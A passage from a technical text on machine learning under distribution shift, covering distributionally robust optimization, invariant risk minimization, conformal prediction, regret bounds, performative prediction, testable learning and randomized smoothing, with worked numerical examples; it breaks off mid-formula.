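Importance weighting corrects for one particular deployment distribution. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) covers a whole set $\mathcal{U}$ of them. It chooses the predictor whose worst risk over the set is lowest:

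$$\min_h \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(h).$$

If the deployment distribution belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, the model's risk on it cannot exceed the maximum risk over $\mathcal{U}$. Apart from sampling error, this is true by definition, so the value of the guarantee depends entirely on the choice of $\mathcal{U}$.

In the two-group example, the risk is 2% plus 18 percentage points times group B's share. If we assume this share is between 10% and 50%, the worst-case risk is 11%. If we allow any mixture, the worst case is a deployment with only group B, where the risk is 20%.

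The set also affects which predictor DRO selects. Suppose the alternative is a cautious predictor that errs on 12% of each group. With the narrow set, DRO keeps the original predictor, because its worst-case error is 11%. With the wide set, the original's worst-case error is 20%, so DRO switches to the cautious one. If the environment doesn't change, users get an error rate of 12% when the original predictor would have given them 3.8%.

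A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so guarding against every mixture means minimizing the risk of the worst group. Researchers call this group DRO. It needs a list of the groups, and obtaining one is often the hard part. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe this problem as circular. We need environments in which the unreliable patterns in the data vary to find out which patterns those are, but we need to know which patterns are unreliable to define such environments.

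### Balls of distributions and their radius

Another way to define the set is to include every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of $Q$'s probability divided by $P$'s. The divergence of the 50/50 mix from the 90/10 mix is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

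A ball of radius 0.51 around the 90/10 mix therefore just reaches the 50/50 mix, and the worst risk over mixes in the ball is 11%. At radius ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the ball includes a deployment with only group B, and the worst risk is 20%.

It isn't necessary to search the ball. Let $r_g$ be the risk in group $g$ and let $\rho$ be the radius. Matymov and colleagues give the formula

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[r_g] = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \frac{\rho + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\lambda r_g}\right]}{\lambda}.$$

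The worst mix multiplies each group's share by $e^{\lambda r_g}$ and rescales, so it moves weight towards groups with high risk. In our example the best $\lambda$ is about 12.2, which boosts group B nine times as much as group A and produces the 50/50 mix. Matymov and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that adds $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ to the average risk. Here that adds 51 percentage points, for a bound of 54%.

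These figures assume that only the mix of groups changes. A ball of the same radius around the distribution of individual examples also includes distributions that shift weight within each group towards the predictor's mistakes. The predictor errs on 3.8% of the training distribution, and it can err on about 35% of a distribution at divergence 0.51. The larger set covers changes nobody thought to list, but for the change that happened, its error bound is three times as high.

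A KL ball cannot protect against group C, because the KL divergence is infinite when deployment produces inputs that training never does. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is the smallest average distance between training and deployment inputs over all ways of pairing them, so a slightly brighter photograph counts as a small change even if the training data contains no identical one.

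Older theory mostly treated Wasserstein DRO as protection against sampling error. The radius in that work shrinks to zero as the training set grows, typically in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d > 2$ dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many examples. A radius that shrinks to zero gives no protection against a lasting difference between two environments.

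Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, keep the radius fixed and bound the loss in the shifted environment. Let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions, $J$ the lowest expected loss that any allowed decision achieves in the training environment, and $L$ a limit on how fast the loss can change as a data point moves. For ordinary training, their result amounts to

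$$\text{deployment loss} \le J + L D + \text{sampling error}.$$

For DRO with radius $r$, it becomes

$$\text{deployment loss} \le J + L \max(D - r,\, 0) + \Lambda_r + \text{sampling error}.$$

The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is the most that the loss of the best training decision can rise within the ball. Both bounds assume that the loss and the data are bounded. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

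The linear dependence on $D$ cannot be improved for ordinary training. Li and colleagues show this with the loss $|1 - xz|$, where $x$ is a decision between 0 and 1 and $z$ is the data. In training $z$ is always 1, so ordinary training chooses $x = 1$ and has zero loss. If $z$ is always $a$ in deployment, the loss is $|1 - a|$, which equals the distance between the two distributions.

This isn't a lower bound for DRO in general, but DRO gains nothing in the example either. With any radius below 1, it also chooses $x = 1$. Its bound is $\max(|1-a| - r, 0) + r$, which is never lower than the bound for ordinary training. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is at most $Lr$, so a radius up to $D$ gives DRO a lower bound than ordinary training only if the best training decision is less sensitive to shifts than $L$ allows.

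Choosing the radius requires some knowledge of the shift. If its size is known, Li and colleagues set $r = D$, which removes the term for the shift and leaves the penalty. If only its direction is known, for example that demand for a product will rise, they pick a plausible shifted distribution and use its distance from the training distribution as the radius.

They also study robust satisficing, an alternative in which the engineer sets an acceptable loss and the method limits how fast the loss can rise above it as the environment changes. In the example, allowing a training loss of 0.2 gives $x = 0.8$. If $z$ moves to 3, the loss is 1.4 instead of 2. According to their analysis, DRO has the better bound when the size of the shift is known, and robust satisficing can have the better bound when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated.

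### Learning what stays the same

A DRO set built from mixtures of the training environments covers only those mixtures. Invariance methods compare several training environments to find relations that might also hold in environments unlike any of them.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with photographs of cows, most on green pasture, and camels, most in deserts. A network trained on these can classify nearly all of them correctly by using the landscape, and then fail on a cow on a beach. If pasture appears behind 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% in another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is not stable. Engineers usually shuffle the photographs into one training set, which destroys this evidence.

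Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a final step $w$, which turns the features into an answer. It requires one final step to be optimal in every training environment $e$ at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

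For squared loss, this means that the average label for given features is the same in every environment where those features occur.

Arjovsky and colleagues work through a small example in which the quantity to predict is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where $X_1$ and the noise both have variance $\sigma^2$. A second input, $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$, is a consequence of $Y$, and its noise has variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

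A regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ a coefficient of 0.09 in the first environment and 0.05 in the second, and gives $X_2$ coefficients of 0.91 and 0.95. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both, so only this relation is invariant. If an intervention later sets $X_2$ to a million, the predictor that uses both inputs is off by about 900,000, while the one that uses only $X_1$ is unaffected.

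The invariant predictor is much less accurate in training, though. Its mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the regressions on both inputs have errors of 0.91 and 0.95. If the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ never changes, the engineer has lost most of the accuracy without any benefit.

Minimizing the worst risk over the two environments would not find the invariant predictor either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks. $X_2$ is an excellent predictor in every such average, so the solution relies on it.

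The constrained problem is hard to solve, so in practice they replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the risk in some environment, the gradient there is nonzero, which adds a penalty. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

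### When there are too few environments

Two environments are enough in the regression example because it has only one misleading input. With more misleading inputs, a learner can combine unstable features into one that only looks stable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) argues formally that IRM can fail with too few training environments.

Let the label $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The feature $X_1 = Y + \text{noise}$ is reliable in every environment. The features $X_2 = sY + \text{noise}$ and $X_3 = tY + \text{noise}$ are unreliable because $s$ and $t$ depend on the environment. All the noise terms are independent, with variance 1. In the first training environment $s = 1$ and $t = 3$, and in the second $s = 3$ and $t = 1$.

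In both environments, the sum of $X_2$ and $X_3$ is $4Y$ plus noise of variance 2, although neither variable alone has a stable relation to the label. A representation made of $X_1$ and this sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint. The predictor built on it has an error rate of 0.13% in both environments, compared with 16% for the predictor that uses only $X_1$, so IRM selects it. If $s$ and $t$ are both $-1$ in deployment, the sum becomes $-2Y$ plus noise, and the selected predictor's error rate rises to 84%, while the error rate of the predictor that uses only $X_1$ stays at 16%.

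A third training environment with $s = 2$ and $t = 1$ would expose the problem, because no combination of the two unreliable features has the same relation to the label in all three. In general, requiring a weighted sum of $d$ such features to behave the same in $E$ environments imposes $E - 1$ equations on the $d$ coefficients, and some nonzero combination satisfies them all if $E \le d$. An image classifier may have hundreds of unreliable features to combine, but few datasets come from that many distinct environments.

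More environments do not help if the method is designed to find the wrong kind of stability. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, explain that different causal structures require incompatible invariances. Under label shift, for example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause the same symptoms at both. Suppose 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it have the symptom. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, half of those with the symptom are ill, but at one where 50% of patients have it, 90% of those with the symptom are ill.

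The IRM constraint rules out predicting from this symptom alone, although the symptom's link to the disease never changes. A correction designed for label shift could use the symptom. Behnam and Wang propose a method that tries to identify the structure from the data, but their theory assumes that the structure is one of three candidates and that the environments vary enough to distinguish them.

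### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction reports a predictor's uncertainty without changing the predictor. For each input, it outputs a set of labels guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label.

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained predictor and a separate set of labelled calibration examples. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, it works as follows.

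1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits the prediction badly. For a classifier, the score could be one minus the probability that it gives to the label.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the 1,000 calibration examples.
3. Sort the scores and take the 901st smallest as the threshold. In general, for $n$ examples and a target of $1-\alpha$, take the one numbered $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.
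4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is at most 901, which happens with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. The proof holds for any predictor, although a bad one will produce large sets.

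Like the risk in Hoeffding's bound, coverage is an average. In the two-group example, a threshold could cover 95% of group A and only 45% of group B and still reach 90% overall. If the groups become equally common, coverage falls to 70%. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for continuous inputs, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every possible input, rather than just on average, for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

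### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the guarantee to covariate shift. If we see the 1,001 examples without knowing which is the new one, each is equally likely to be it under exchangeability, but under covariate shift the probability is proportional to the weight $w(x)$ from importance weighting. This is because an input that is more common in deployment than in training is more likely to have come from deployment.

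Replacing equal probabilities with these gives the weighted method. For a new input $x$, the threshold is the smallest value $q$ such that

$$\sum_{i:\, S_i \le q} w(X_i) \ge (1-\alpha)\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(x)\right],$$

where $S_i$ is the score of calibration example $i$. If the weights are exactly right, up to a constant factor, coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$. In a demonstration on measurements of airfoil noise, an artificial shift reduced ordinary coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratios brought it back to 90.8%. A version for label shift, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas, uses the ratio of label frequencies instead.

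Unfamiliar inputs are less dangerous here than in importance weighting. In the two-group example, the weights of 1,000 calibration examples add up to about 1,000. If a new input has a weight above 111, the calibration examples make up less than 90% of the total weight, so no finite threshold satisfies the inequality and the method outputs every label. A user can see that this answer is useless, whereas the weighted risk estimate left out group C without any sign in the result.

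Lin and colleagues found that this becomes a serious problem for language models. They convert each prompt into a list of several hundred numbers that represent its meaning and estimate the weights from those lists. When the new prompts differ a lot from the calibration prompts, the new prompts' weights are so large that the sets can include every possible answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new prompt's weight with a fixed one, by default the largest weight in the calibration data. This keeps the sets informative, but the original proof of 90% coverage no longer applies, and a separate bound replaces it.

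### Coverage without exchangeability

What if the weights are unknown and the labelling rule may have changed too? Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the coverage that conformal prediction can lose in that case. Before seeing the data, the user gives each calibration example a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of examples, including the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new example and example $i$ swapped. Then

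$$\text{lost coverage} \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \, \mathrm{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and coverage stays at its target whatever the weights. But weighted conformal prediction loses its guarantee if the estimated weights imply a shift when there is none.

For independent examples, $\mathrm{TV}(Z, Z^i)$ is at most $2t - t^2$, where $t$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new example. In the two-group example $t = 0.4$, so with equal weights the bound allows a loss of 64 percentage points and guarantees only 26% coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a simpler bound for this kind of abrupt shift. It limits the loss to $t$, which guarantees 50% coverage. The actual coverage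 is 70%.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gets generally tighter bounds from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the chances that a score falls below each threshold. At the threshold in our example, that chance drops from 90% to 70%, so coverage falls by the same 20 percentage points. Measuring the drop directly requires labelled deployment data, because the scores depend on the true labels.

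The bound of Barber and colleagues is more useful for gradual drift, where recent examples resemble the new one more than old ones do. Suppose the examples arrive one at a time and the total variation distance to the new example grows by 0.001 with each step back in time. With equal weights on the last 1,000 examples, the bound allows coverage to fall by 67 percentage points. If each example instead gets 95% of the weight of the one after it, the allowed fall is less than 4 points, so coverage is at least 86%. However, these weights reduce the effective sample used to set the threshold to about 39 examples.

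Someone still has to choose the weights in advance, and the guarantee is informative only if the drift is as slow as that person believes. Lin and colleagues describe the choice as heuristic and as an open question. Conformal methods that adjust over time don't need this choice because they adjust based on how often their prediction sets miss the true label, but they do need labels to keep arriving after deployment.

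## Guarantees that assume little about the new environment

Unlike importance weighting, robust optimization and weighted conformal prediction, the guarantees in this section don't require anyone to describe the shift before deployment. Some hold for every possible sequence of data, some for any distribution of deployment inputs, and some for one input at a time. They can assume less because their conclusions are weaker. For example, a theorem may only compare a system's error with that of other predictors, or it may let the system refuse to answer.

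### Regret bounds

Suppose an engineer has $N$ trained predictors and doesn't know which suits the new environment. In each of $T$ rounds, an algorithm picks one predictor and follows its answer. It then observes every predictor's loss for that round, a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight.

The standard method is the multiplicative weights algorithm. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and it picks predictors with probability proportional to their weights. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) writes the probability of picking predictor $i$ in round $t$ as

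$$p_{i,t} = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\eta L_{j,t-1}}},$$

where $L_{i,t-1}$ is the predictor's total loss so far.

The proof of the regret bound follows the sum of the weights, which starts at $N$. At the end, the sum is at least the weight of the best predictor, $e^{-\eta L_{\min}}$. In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least $\eta$ times the algorithm's expected loss, minus $\eta^2/8$. (This step uses the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality.) Combining the two facts gives

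$$L_{\text{alg}} - L_{\min} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best step size is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. With 10 predictors and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.043 and the bound is 107, or about 0.011 per round. The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from.

*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that this bound is tight for long runs and an even number of predictors. The worst case is a fixed sequence in which two halves of the predictors take turns being right, and then a single predictor is right in each of the last $T^{3/4}$ rounds. While the halves alternate, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to the half that was just right and is about to be wrong. In our example, the first 9,000 rounds contribute about 48 and finding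 the winner in the last 1,000 contributes about 54, for a total of 102, close to the bound of 107. The paper also proves that changing the step size over time cannot reduce the worst case by more than a third.

A regret bound only compares the algorithm with the predictors it was given. If each of them is wrong 40% of the time in the new environment, the algorithm may be wrong 41% of the time.

The best *fixed* predictor can also be a poor standard. Suppose one predictor is always right for the first 5,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 5,000, a second does the reverse, and the other eight are always wrong. The best fixed predictor makes 5,000 mistakes, so the bound for the algorithm is 5,107. Multiplicative weights makes about 5,040. Halfway through, the first predictor's weight is about $10^{93}$ times the second's, so the algorithm keeps following the first predictor almost to the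 end. Switching to the second predictor at the halfway point would have avoided nearly all of these mistakes.

### When the environment reacts to the learner

Regret compares the algorithm with a fixed predictor on the same data. But if the data depend on the algorithm's choices, that predictor would have received different data. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that an algorithm can then achieve low regret by raising the losses of the predictors it is compared with. For example, it could keep choosing an action that causes the environment to give every action a loss of 1 in the next round. Its regret would be almost zero, even though it would lose 1 in every round after the first.

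Policy regret compares the algorithm's loss with what it would have lost by making one fixed choice from the start. No algorithm can keep policy regret small in every environment. Suppose that starting with one of ten predictors causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the algorithm does next, and that starting with any of the others causes no loss. An algorithm that picks its first predictor at random has a 10% chance of picking the bad one, so its expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000. Its ordinary regret is zero because its later choices don't affect the losses.

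A guarantee is possible if the environment reacts only to the last $m$ choices. Arora and colleagues make the algorithm repeat each choice for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, so that only the first $m$ rounds of a batch still depend on earlier choices. If the original algorithm has regret at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, its policy regret is now at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

EXP3 is an algorithm that receives only the loss of the predictor it picked. With 10 predictors and a million rounds, its ordinary regret is at most 0.013 per round. If the loss also depends on the previous choice, EXP3 can be run in batches. The best batch length is then about 29 rounds, and the bound on policy regret is 0.10 per round, about eight times as high.

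In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data, as with the lender whose applicants start wearing Oxford shoes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift in response to deployment. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a model as performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The paper also defines a model as performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once the environment has reacted.

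Retraining doesn't always converge. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example in which the true value is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. Earlier theorems excluded such cases by assuming that the population reacts weakly and smoothly to predictions, but real populations don't always do so. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and actual graduation rates jump there.

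Farina and Perdomo prove a stability result that makes no assumption about the reaction. After any low-regret algorithm runs for $T$ rounds, choosing at random among the models it produced gives a mixture that is stable to within the average regret per round. In the example, an equal mixture of predicting exactly 1/2 and predicting slightly more is almost stable, although no single prediction is.

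But a stable model can be inaccurate. Suppose a lender predicts that 50% of borrowers will default, so it charges high interest, which causes 50% to default. If it predicted 10%, it would charge less and only 10% would default. Both predictions are stable, but their average squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09. An algorithm that always predicts 50% has no regret, because 50% is the best fixed prediction for the data it sees. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) therefore measures regret against the performatively optimal model, and aims for bounds that depend only on the complexity of the environment's reaction.

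### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction sets its threshold once, for a chosen miss rate $\alpha$, and loses its guarantee when the data shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the rate used to set the threshold vary over time. After each prediction, they update it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{error}_t),$$

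where $\text{error}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.001.

The guarantee follows from bookkeeping. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method outputs every possible label, so it cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the method outputs the empty set, so it misses and $\alpha_t$ falls. Therefore $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates gives

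$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{error}_t),$$

and since the left-hand side is limited, the average error cannot be far from $\alpha$:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{error}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and there are 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is $0.91/100$, or about 0.9 percentage points. So the sets miss between 9.1% and 10.9% of the time, whatever the data are. This bound doesn't assume exchangeability, and it holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

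The guarantee covers only the average miss rate. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee for each step is impossible in this setting. For example, suppose a hospital has 900 very easy cases followed by 100 very hard ones. The sets contain the true label in every easy case, which raises $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 1 and shrinks the sets. They can then miss in all 100 hard cases, which brings $\alpha_t$ back to 0.1. The overall miss rate is exactly 10%, even though the sets failed in every case where the hospital most needed them.

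Prediction sets can also achieve the long-run average coverage without being informative. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a deliberately useless method that ignores the data and outputs only infinite and empty sets. For 90% coverage, it would output an infinite set in nine of every ten rounds and an empty set in the other. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same criticism of long-run coverage as a goal.

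Gibbs and Candès do bound the error at a single time, but only under stronger assumptions. The environment must follow a hidden Markov model, meaning that the distribution depends on an unseen state that changes at random, and the process must have settled into a steady pattern. Let $\Delta$ be the average change per round in the ideal value of $\alpha_t$. When miscoverage changes one-for-one with $\alpha_t$, the mean squared gap between actual and target miscoverage is at most

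$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Delta + \frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.00005$, this comes to about 0.01, which allows a typical gap of up to 10 percentage points. That is as large as the target, even though the ideal value moves by only half a percentage point per hundred rounds. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up paper, proves a similar bound without assuming the hidden Markov model or requiring the size of the shift to be known.

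A larger $\gamma$ makes the sets adapt faster to shifts but fluctuate more. If the data turn out to be i.i.d., a shrinking step size is better. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), suitable shrinking step sizes keep the long-run guarantee for fixed, bounded scores and make the threshold converge.

In their tests, Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and reported four in detail, chosen because a fixed threshold clearly failed on them. Fixed-threshold coverage for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows, but it varied much more when they scored errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility. They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US election, ordering about 3,000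 counties by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped when results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near its target.

In both tests the true value arrived after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès leave open what to do when labels come late or in large batches. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where a diagnosis may take months to confirm.

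### Permission to reject a new environment

Without deployment labels, a learner cannot promise low error in every environment. But it could promise low error *whenever it agrees to make predictions*. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a definition. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It must either reject or accept and output a predictor, subject to two conditions that each hold with high probability:

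- If it accepts, the predictor's deployment error is at most $\epsilon$.
- If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. Testing directly whether the two distributions are close is impractical because the number of samples needed generally grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

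One method in the paper looks for inputs for which the training data don't determine the answer. For example, suppose a disease is present exactly when the level of a blood marker exceeds some unknown cut-off. The training data contain 10,000 patients whose marker levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest level in a healthy patient is 0.6000, and the lowest in a sick patient is 0.6002.

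1. Find all the rules that fit the training labels. Here they are the cut-offs between 0.6000 and 0.6002.
2. Find the disagreement region, where these rules give different answers. It is the same narrow interval.
3. Measure the share of unlabelled deployment inputs that fall in this region.
4. Accept if the share is small, for example at most 0.5%.

Outside the region, every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer as the true rule, so the predictor's error cannot exceed the share of deployment inputs inside the region. With 10,000 deployment inputs, Hoeffding's margin is 1.4 percentage points, so if the algorithm accepts, the error is guaranteed to be at most 1.9%. If nothing has shifted, only about 0.02% of inputs fall in the region and the algorithm accepts.

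The algorithm can also accept patients after a very large shift. If every deployment patient has a marker above 0.9, none falls in the disagreement region. The algorithm would even accept patients with a marker of 1.7, a value that never occurs in training and would get infinite weight in importance weighting. This relies on the assumption that one cut-off is correct everywhere. If very high markers came from a harmless condition instead, the algorithm would still accept those patients and give wrong answers, and unlabelled data could not reveal the problem.

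With many input dimensions, the analogue of a cut-off is a halfspace, a rule that labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. If the boundary passes through the centre of the training data, the disagreement region is a thin wedge and the method is efficient. But if the boundary lies far from the centre, all the training examples may have the same label and so barely restrict where the boundary could be. The number of examples the method needs then grows exponentially with the dimension.

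For such cases, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of the input coordinates. Their algorithm rejects if the moments up to some degree $k$ differ noticeably between the training and deployment inputs. The method works for rules that fit between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The squared gap between the polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, the average gap stays small in deployment. When the rule's boundary is far from most training inputs, this certifies that the label most of them share is still the most common one in deployment. The comparison takes a lot of computation, though, because 100 input coordinates have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4.

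The proofs put no conditions on the deployment inputs but strong ones on the training inputs, which most of them assume follow a Gaussian distribution or a uniform distribution over binary vectors. Even then, some simple classes of rules take too long to learn with such a guarantee. One example is convex sets, where an input is positive if it lies inside some region without dents or holes. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with this guarantee needs time exponential in the dimension for convex sets, while ordinary learning needs time exponential in roughly the square root of the dimension.

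These guarantees also require an assumption about the labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that if no rule in the class fits both environments perfectly, any learner's error guarantee must include a multiple of $\lambda$, the smallest combined error from the domain adaptation bound. Stavropoulos notes that the standard guarantee allows three times the best possible error even when nothing has shifted. His stricter version, based on shift multiaccuracy, brings this type of learning into line with ordinary learning theory, but it is also subject to that theory's lower bounds on computing time.

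### Extension to neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from classification to networks that predict numbers. The test builds features from both the training and the deployment inputs, then checks whether these features vary and correlate similarly in the two environments. If they do, a predictor that is close to a good network in training is also close to it in deployment.

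For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (smooth, S-shaped functions), the running time is polynomial in the input dimension, the size of the labels and $1/\epsilon$. The training inputs must be bounded, and polynomials of them must not take rare, enormous values. The deployment inputs can have any distribution, but the deployment labels must not be extremely large too often, and the paper proves that some such limit is necessary. The error bound again includes $\lambda$.

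Deeper networks are much harder. For general networks with $k$ units in the first hidden layer and depth $t$, the running time contains a factor of about $2^{k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon}$. Even for a network with $k = 100$ and $t = 3$, which is far smaller than modern networks, the exponent at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 40,000 before constants and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm fits a kind of polynomial regression instead of training a neural network in the usual way. The regression predicts about as well as the best network in the class, but an engineer who trains a network by gradient descent and then runs the same test would not get the guarantee.

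### Refusing single inputs

Rejecting a whole environment is wasteful if only some of its inputs are unfamiliar. A PQ learner instead outputs a classifier that can abstain on individual inputs. Under the definition in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), the probability that the classifier both answers and is wrong on a deployment input must be at most $\epsilon$, and the probability that it abstains on a training input must also be at most $\epsilon$.

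The classifier therefore abstains on at most a share $\mathrm{TV} + \epsilon$ of deployment inputs, where TV is the total variation distance between the input distributions. In the two-group example, the distance is 0.4, so with $\epsilon = 1\%$ it abstains on at most 41% of inputs. The total variation bound on error had the same 40-point term, but here the term covers abstentions instead of possible mistakes.

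The $\epsilon$ is a share of all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. If it abstains on 95% of them, an overall error rate of 1% could mean that 20% of its answers are wrong. If the training and deployment inputs don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the classifier may abstain on everything.

Goel and colleagues give the first algorithms for this problem whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the input dimension, for classes such as halfspaces and decision trees. The algorithms search for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the deployment inputs than on the training inputs. Nearly all the inputs where this polynomial is very large must be unfamiliar, so the classifier abstains on them. The algorithms repeat the search until no such polynomial remains.

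The problem takes much longer to solve when the labels are noisy. With Gaussian training inputs of dimension $d$, learning a halfspace takes time $d^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$ if some halfspace fits the labels perfectly, and about $d^{1/\epsilon^4}$ if none does. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, that is about 40,000 steps without noise and $100^{10{,}000}$ with it.

The same technique improves learners that accept or reject a whole environment. Earlier versions based on moments could reject because of a tiny shift, since a few extreme inputs can change a high-degree moment a lot. The new ones must accept whenever the total variation distance is at most a constant multiple of $\epsilon$. They may still reject the 40-point shift in the two-group example. So these guarantees prevent unnoticed failures, but they don't ensure that the system is usable in the new environment.

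### Randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof about a system's output for one input and a stated set of variations of that input. It needs no assumption about the distribution of inputs, because the system can compute a new certificate for each one.

Randomized smoothing produces such certificates for any classifier, however large. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and outputs the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives the answer "cat" on a share $p > 1/2$ of all possible noisy copies. Then the smoothed answer stays "cat" for every input within a distance

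$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

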